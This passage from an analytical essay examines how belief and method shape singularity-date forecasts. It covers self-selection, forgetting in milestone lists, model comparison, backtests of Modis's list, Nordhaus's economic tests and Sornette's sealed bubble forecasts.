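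The conditions rule out any φ even slightly different from 1. If knowledge is now growing by 2% a year, it becomes infinite in 5,000 years with φ = 1.01, and it started from nothing 5,000 years ago with φ = 0.99. A century from now, the growth rate would be about 2.04% in the first case and 1.96% in the second. No economic series is accurate enough to distinguish these from a constant 2%, so ruling out these values of φ depends on an assumption about the very distant past and future rather than on the data.

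This is not necessarily prejudice, since Hakenes and Irmen state their conditions openly and an infinite amount of knowledge sounds impossible. But the conditions matter only if the equation has to hold for all time, and Sandberg doesn't require that.

Sandberg supports his remark about growth economists with only this pair of authors. The economists Kremer, whose model has a singularity, and Roodman, who let the data determine φ, are clear exceptions. To establish a general bias, someone would have to check many growth papers to see whether their authors considered φ above 1 before rejecting it.

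People can also expect too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. An expert could do so by using a slow curve, a fast curve with outdated measurements, or no curve at all, so this finding is not direct evidence about the choice of equation.

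An underestimate need not come from scepticism. Cotra assumed slightly faster growth than the long-run trend when predicting METR's time horizons, and the prediction still looked too low within weeks. Before blaming the experts' error on sceptical beliefs, one would want to know whether the most sceptical panel members chose slower models and made larger errors than other members with the same information.

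### Belief, evidence or who enters the field?

If most people who publish singularity fits believe in a singularity, there are at least three possible reasons. Belief may influence the choice of equation, as Sandberg suspects. The fit may have convinced the author, which would be a good reason to believe. Or believers may be more likely to work on the subject.

The last possibility can create a strong correlation even if every analyst is fair. Suppose a field has 100 believers and 100 doubters. Half the believers think the question deserves a paper, but only a tenth of the doubters do. All 60 authors choose the equation that fits best, regardless of their beliefs, and half the time it is a hyperbola. Believers then publish 25 of the 30 hyperbolas.

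Believers also publish 25 of the 30 papers that find no singularity, so comparing these with the papers that do find one could show whether the field is fair or biased. But some papers that find no singularity may be missing, because ordinary growth is less interesting to write about and to publish. If those papers never appear, a fair field can look just like a biased one.

Experiments on peer review separate these explanations best. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic one in which each psychologist assessed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a university building. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the manuscript in which the activists had higher well-being. An experiment with Norwegian researchers and a fictitious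 study of majority–minority relations had a similar result.

Each reviewer read a randomly assigned version, and the methods were the same in every version, so neither better evidence nor self-selection can explain the difference. Reviewers' beliefs affected how they judged a method, which makes it more plausible that analysts' beliefs affect how they judge their own. However, choosing an equation is a different task from reviewing someone else's paper.

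The immigration experiment rules out fewer alternative explanations. The organisers asked researchers about immigration before the analysis, so its results can't have shaped their answers. Earlier research could have, though, and nobody assigned views at random. Borjas and Breznau got similar results when they also adjusted for whether researchers expected the hypothesis to be true. If the effect they found is real, this suggests that wanting a result mattered separately from expecting it. Sandberg warns mainly about the influence of expectations, whereas Schmidhuber's disclosure concerns what he wanted.

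For singularity models themselves, the only evidence comes from individual histories. Korotayev doubted the milestone lists until he fitted them, and Panov turned to studying the slowdown of science after publishing a singularity date of 2004. Evidence seems to have changed both men's beliefs, but nobody recorded what either expected before he began, and we can't tell from these histories what either would have concluded if the same numbers had been labeled differently.

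## Safeguards for fitting and forecasting with singularity models

Some safeguards estimate a bias and correct for it. Others make analysts commit to their choices before seeing what date those choices produce. Each deals with only part of the problem. For example, a sealed forecast stops an analyst from picking convenient events afterwards, but it does not correct for events that everyone has forgotten.

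### Estimating forgetting and growth together

Comparing lists compiled in different decades can separate the true rate of events from the retention function. Dividing the number of eighteenth-century entries on a list from 2000 by the number on a list from 1900 cancels the true rate, so the ratio measures only how much was forgotten between 1900 and 2000.

Suppose retention falls as 1/τ^p, where p = 0 means no forgetting and p = 1 is the 1/τ rule. The middle of the eighteenth century was 150 years old in 1900 and 250 years old in 2000, so

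entries on the 2000 list / entries on the 1900 list = (150/250)^p.

If the older list has 40 entries from that century and the newer one has 28, p is about 0.7. The analyst can then estimate p and the growth curve together, so that uncertainty about forgetting widens the range for t*.

This assumes that both compilers were equally strict. A more generous compiler in 2000 would include more events from every century, which would look like less forgetting. An analyst can correct for this by measuring how the ratio of sixteenth- to eighteenth-century entries changes between the lists. Under the 1/τ rule, this ratio rises by about 30%. To detect that rise despite ordinary random variation in the counts, an analyst needs about 240 entries from each century on each list, compared with about 30 if the compilers are known to be equally strict. Lists of 27 milestones are far too short, but reference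 books with thousands of entries, like the one Huebner used, might be long enough.

Even very long lists compiled a century apart can't fully show how events are forgotten. If forgetting is exponential, each century's count shrinks by the same factor as a list ages by 100 years. A stricter compiler would have the same effect, so comparing the lists can't distinguish the two. Agriculture began 11,000 years ago, so a century between lists changes its age by less than 1%, and the comparison provides almost no information about forgetting over such long spans. Events that left no trace are missing from both lists.

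### Choosing events before fitting the curve

The simplest protection against cherry-picking is to publish the selection rules before compiling the list of milestones. The rules should cover what counts as a milestone, how to date it, when to merge two events, and where the list ends. The merging rule matters most, and merging events that fall within a fixed number of years of each other is safer than merging by the ratio of their ages. A fixed interval is impractical for ten billion years of history but easy to use for the last thousand.

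People who don't know the hypothesis should then rate the candidate events in random order. The raters should differ in age, since people overrate events from their youth. Nobody seems to have compiled a milestone list this way, so there is no direct evidence of how much it would change the result.

Such raters can still produce a hyperbola if the analyst gives them the wrong pool of candidate events. If they accept the same share of events from every period, a pool with equally many events from each doubling of age produces a list that looks hyperbolic, while a pool with equally many from each century produces one that looks steady. The rules therefore have to cover how the pool is chosen. The raters are also subject to the same memory effects as everyone else alive at the time.

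Finally, the analyst should report t* for every defensible list, period and equation. Teams with identical data can reach very different results, so reporting only one fit gives a misleading impression of precision. But the range of results covers only the variants somebody thought of, and people will disagree about which are defensible.

### Comparing equations on held-out data

Sandberg suggests that a model's predictions may matter less than its ability to show how changes in assumptions affect the outcome. This is a good reason to fit exponential, hyperbolic, logistic and piecewise curves side by side and measure their errors on the same scale.

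Equations with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common one is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of adjustable numbers. The lowest AIC wins. With 27 points, one extra adjustable number has to reduce S by about 7% to pay for itself. The three that Johansen and Sornette added for their oscillations would have to reduce it by about 20%.

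This form of AIC assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't in a population series. It also doesn't account for equations the analyst tried and abandoned, or for events left off the list.

A stricter test uses held-out data: the analyst fits each equation to the earlier part of a series and scores it on the later part. For example, a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through a world population of 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5 billion in 1987. For later years, they predict the following populations, in billions:

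| Equation | 1998 | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | 6.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Hyperbola | 7.1 | 13.2 | 92.5 |
| Actual | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The hyperbola fails this test badly, but it is clearly the best of the three equations when the same test is applied to an earlier period. Fitted to the populations in 1850 and 1950, the hyperbola predicts 4.5 billion people in 1987, the exponential 3.4 billion and the straight line 3.0 billion. The actual figure was 5 billion. Doing well on held-out data is real evidence for an equation, but it can't rule out a later change in the pattern. A piecewise curve with a break around 1970 would fit both periods, though nobody could have estimated that break from data that ended in 1950.

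Analysts who disagree can also design the test together before running it. They need to agree on the data source, the cut-off date, the error measure, and how large a difference counts. This would prevent disputes like the one over immigration research, but it doesn't guarantee a good test, since both sides may overlook the same flaw.

### The backtest

A backtest checks whether an analyst using the same method in the past would have found the same singularity date. The steps are these:

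1. Fix the equation and the fitting method.
2. Choose a series of past cut-off dates.
3. Delete all data after the first cut-off.
4. Fit the equation, and record t* and its interval.
5. Repeat for each later cut-off.
6. Plot t* against the cut-off date.

If growth is hyperbolic, the estimate of t* should remain stable as data are added, and its intervals should narrow. An estimate that keeps moving later, as the one for world population has since 1987, is evidence against hyperbolic growth.

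The table applies this to the recent part of Modis's 2002 list, from the fall of Rome onward. Each fit fixes the numerator at 2.054, as in Korotayev's curve, and finds the t* that minimises the squared errors in the logarithms of the gaps. The last row adds AI in 2023, as Modis now does. The interval is the range of fitted dates when one gap at a time is left out.

| Last milestone used | t* | Range |
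|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 2150 | 2106–2411 |
| 1900 | 2053 | 2042–2150 |
| 1950 | 2012 | 2008–2053 |
| 1995 | 2032 | 2012–2044 |
| 2023 | 2045 | 2032–2050 |

The date first moves earlier by more than a century, then later by about half a year per calendar year. If the gaps had stopped shrinking, it would eventually move later by about a full year per calendar year. The test is therefore inconclusive for the hyperbola. Keeping the numerator fixed also means the early fits use some later information, which makes the early rows look more stable than they should.

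A more serious problem is that deleting recent entries from a list doesn't recreate an older list. Someone compiling a list in 1900 would have remembered far more of the nineteenth century than Modis did a hundred years later. If turning points came at a steady rate and 1/τ forgetting produced the whole pattern, a list from 2000 would still pass the backtest, because it would give a t* of about 2000 at every cut-off.

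Supporters of a model can dismiss an early failure as premature. The physicist Didier Sornette, who worked with Johansen on fitting world population data, also applies hyperbolic curves with oscillations to stock market bubbles. Feigenbaum found that the oscillations before one crash were no longer statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001) that, without that year, they would have concluded that a prediction so far ahead was not warranted. That is a fair answer, but they also conceded that they had not stated a precise method for predicting crashes. Before running a backtest, the analyst should decide how much data a forecast needs.

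### How precise can a singularity date be?

Analysts can test a fitting method on artificial data with a known t*. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, generated 1,000 series that resembled the Hong Kong stock index before the 1987 crash. The average estimate settled on the true date about 60 trading days beforehand. For any single series, however, the estimate of t* had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining, because changing t* and the timing of the oscillations together hardly affects the fit.

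Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, acknowledge the problem but think a better search method deals with it. In their test, the series covered 240 days and the bubble ended on day 300. Their estimates of the end date averaged day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days, a third of the 60 days between the end of the data and the end of the bubble.

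Both groups therefore find a large uncertainty even when the data follow the model exactly. If the same proportions held for a milestone list that ends in 1995 and gives a singularity date of 2029, the standard deviation of that date would be 11 to 17 years. This is only a rough guide because milestones are very different from daily prices, but there are also far fewer milestones than prices.

Sornette and colleagues recommend fitting the model over many time windows, because the start of a bubble can't be dated exactly. Brée and colleagues warn that the spread of the resulting dates need not match the true uncertainty, and think published forecast ranges are probably too narrow. An analyst can check this by counting how often the ranges contain the true date in artificial series. An equally important check is to count how often the method finds a singularity in artificial series that have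 none.

### Nordhaus's tests of an approaching singularity

A model usually predicts more than one curve. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; a draft of Nordhaus, 2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what else should change in an economy near a singularity, then looked for those changes in US data.

In Nordhaus's model, firms use labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If it is below 1, scarce labour holds growth back however good computers become. If it is above 1, firms rely more and more on capital, which produces more capital, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25, with the productivity of capital rising by 10% a year, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about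 70 years.

Nordhaus's model has no t* in the strict sense. In the long run, its growth rate rises exponentially, so output remains finite at every date. He instead dates the singularity to the year in which economic growth passes 20%. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of national income is about 80%.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
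| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, but the share of computers has fallen recently | Positive |
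| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | No broad sign up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should appear unusually productive.

Nordhaus also tested whether shifts in demand could speed up growth, using 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Overall growth would speed up if people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. The share spent on those goods fell slightly instead, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a rising share would not have produced a singularity, because shifting demand can raise overall growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

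At current trends, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century to reach 80%. These are straight-line projections, so they can't show when the shares would reach that level if growth sped up. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises the tests as showing that the singularity is "not before 2100", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Most of the data end in 2014 or 2015 and could not reveal an acceleration that began later.

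The tests are still a good safeguard because they could have supported a singularity, and two of them did. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reports that an earlier version rejected four of the six predictions. The tests also make it harder to succeed by choosing a convenient curve, since the model has to match several different series. But they apply to only one mechanism, so the rejections count against Nordhaus's version of the singularity more than against hyperbolic growth driven by, say, a growing number of researchers.

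### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried a different safeguard, the sealed forecast. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), they set out to test whether they could identify bubbles in progress and predict when they would end. They planned to keep each forecast document secret and publish only its cryptographic hash, a string of letters and numbers computed from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the forecast. The secrecy was meant to keep the forecasts from influencing the markets.

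Their equation is closely related to the population equation. The price stays finite at the critical date, but its growth rate rises without limit as that date approaches. Each week they scanned thousands of price series, fitted the equation over many time windows, and chose the assets with the strongest signals. For each asset, they gave two date ranges for the end of the bubble, a narrow one that should contain it 60% of the time and a wide one that should contain it 90% of the time. They released the first four forecasts in May 2010.

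| Asset | Narrow window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | Growth stalled in the window; an 11% fall came later |
| Merrill Lynch bond index | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | Growth slowed one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall, then a plateau |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall, then a recovery |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, said the bond bubble had ended too early, and found cotton ambiguous. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* was more favourable, reporting a clear change in all four.

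Although the hash fixed the forecasts, the group had not precisely defined success, and they acknowledged at the start that a precise definition would have been desirable. A forecast could count as correct whether the bubble ended in a crash or a slowdown. The wide window for gold also lasted almost 11 months.

The second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), covered seven assets and gave dates for four. The third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), covered 27 assets and gave dates for 25. The authors scored themselves from −1 to 1 and called the scores "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 dated forecasts got the top score for timing, and at least three got the lowest.

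At least 20 of those 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. They were all responding to much the same market movement, so the result is closer to one successful forecast than to 15. The experiment also needed a comparison group, such as assets that had risen just as fast but that the method had not selected, to show whether the forecasts did better than chance.

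Critics also objected to how the group treated earlier forecasts. Falkenblog's *Dishonest Forecasters* (2010) complained that Sornette's website did not mention his wrong prediction of a US stock market crash in 2003–04. A commenter defended him, pointing to the hashes and to his open admission of failed forecasts. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* made a similar complaint about an unreported prediction that Japanese government bonds would crash in 1995. According to *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Johansen later argued that the bonds had declined smoothly instead. Publishing every forecast isn't enough if a smooth decline can count as a successful crash forecast.

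The economist Silvio Borner told Swissinfo that timing was crucial because an investor who gets out of a bubble too early also loses. MIT Technology Review (2010) raised the concern that if many people used such forecasts, the predictions could cause violent corrections. Sealing forecasts prevents this during an experiment, but not once people trade on the method.

Long-range singularity forecasts need a definition of success, a comparison forecast and an outcome that counts as failure. They don't have to be kept secret, because a public, dated document fixes their content just as well.

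### A protocol for one milestone list

The Modis list with AI added provides a convenient test, because the two sides predict very different dates for the next milestone. The hyperbola in the last row of the backtest puts it in about 2034 and another in about 2039. Modis's bell curve puts the next one between 2050 and 2052. An analyst could proceed like this:

1. Publish the list, both equations and all predicted dates now. Supporters of both forecasts should approve the remaining steps.
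2. In 2045, ask people who don't know the hypothesis to rate a large pool of events from 1900 to 2040, with equally many candidates from each decade. The pool should include Modis's milestones for 1950 and 1995.
3. Count an event as a new milestone if it dates from 2024 to 2040 and its median rating is at least as high as the lower of those two.
4. Publish the ratings and the result, whatever they are.

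If no event qualifies, the analyst drops the hyperbola, because the gap after AI would be at least 17 years instead of the predicted 11. The recent gaps on the list have typically missed the curve by about a fifth, so this would be an unusually large error. Refitting with a later t* would create a new model, which would need its own forecast and test.

If two or more events qualify, the analyst drops the bell curve. One event would be inconclusive. Raters in 2045 will probably overrate recent events, which favours the hyperbola, so its success would be weaker evidence than its failure. The test can't establish that the bell curve is right, because steady gaps of 28 years would also put the next milestone in 2051.
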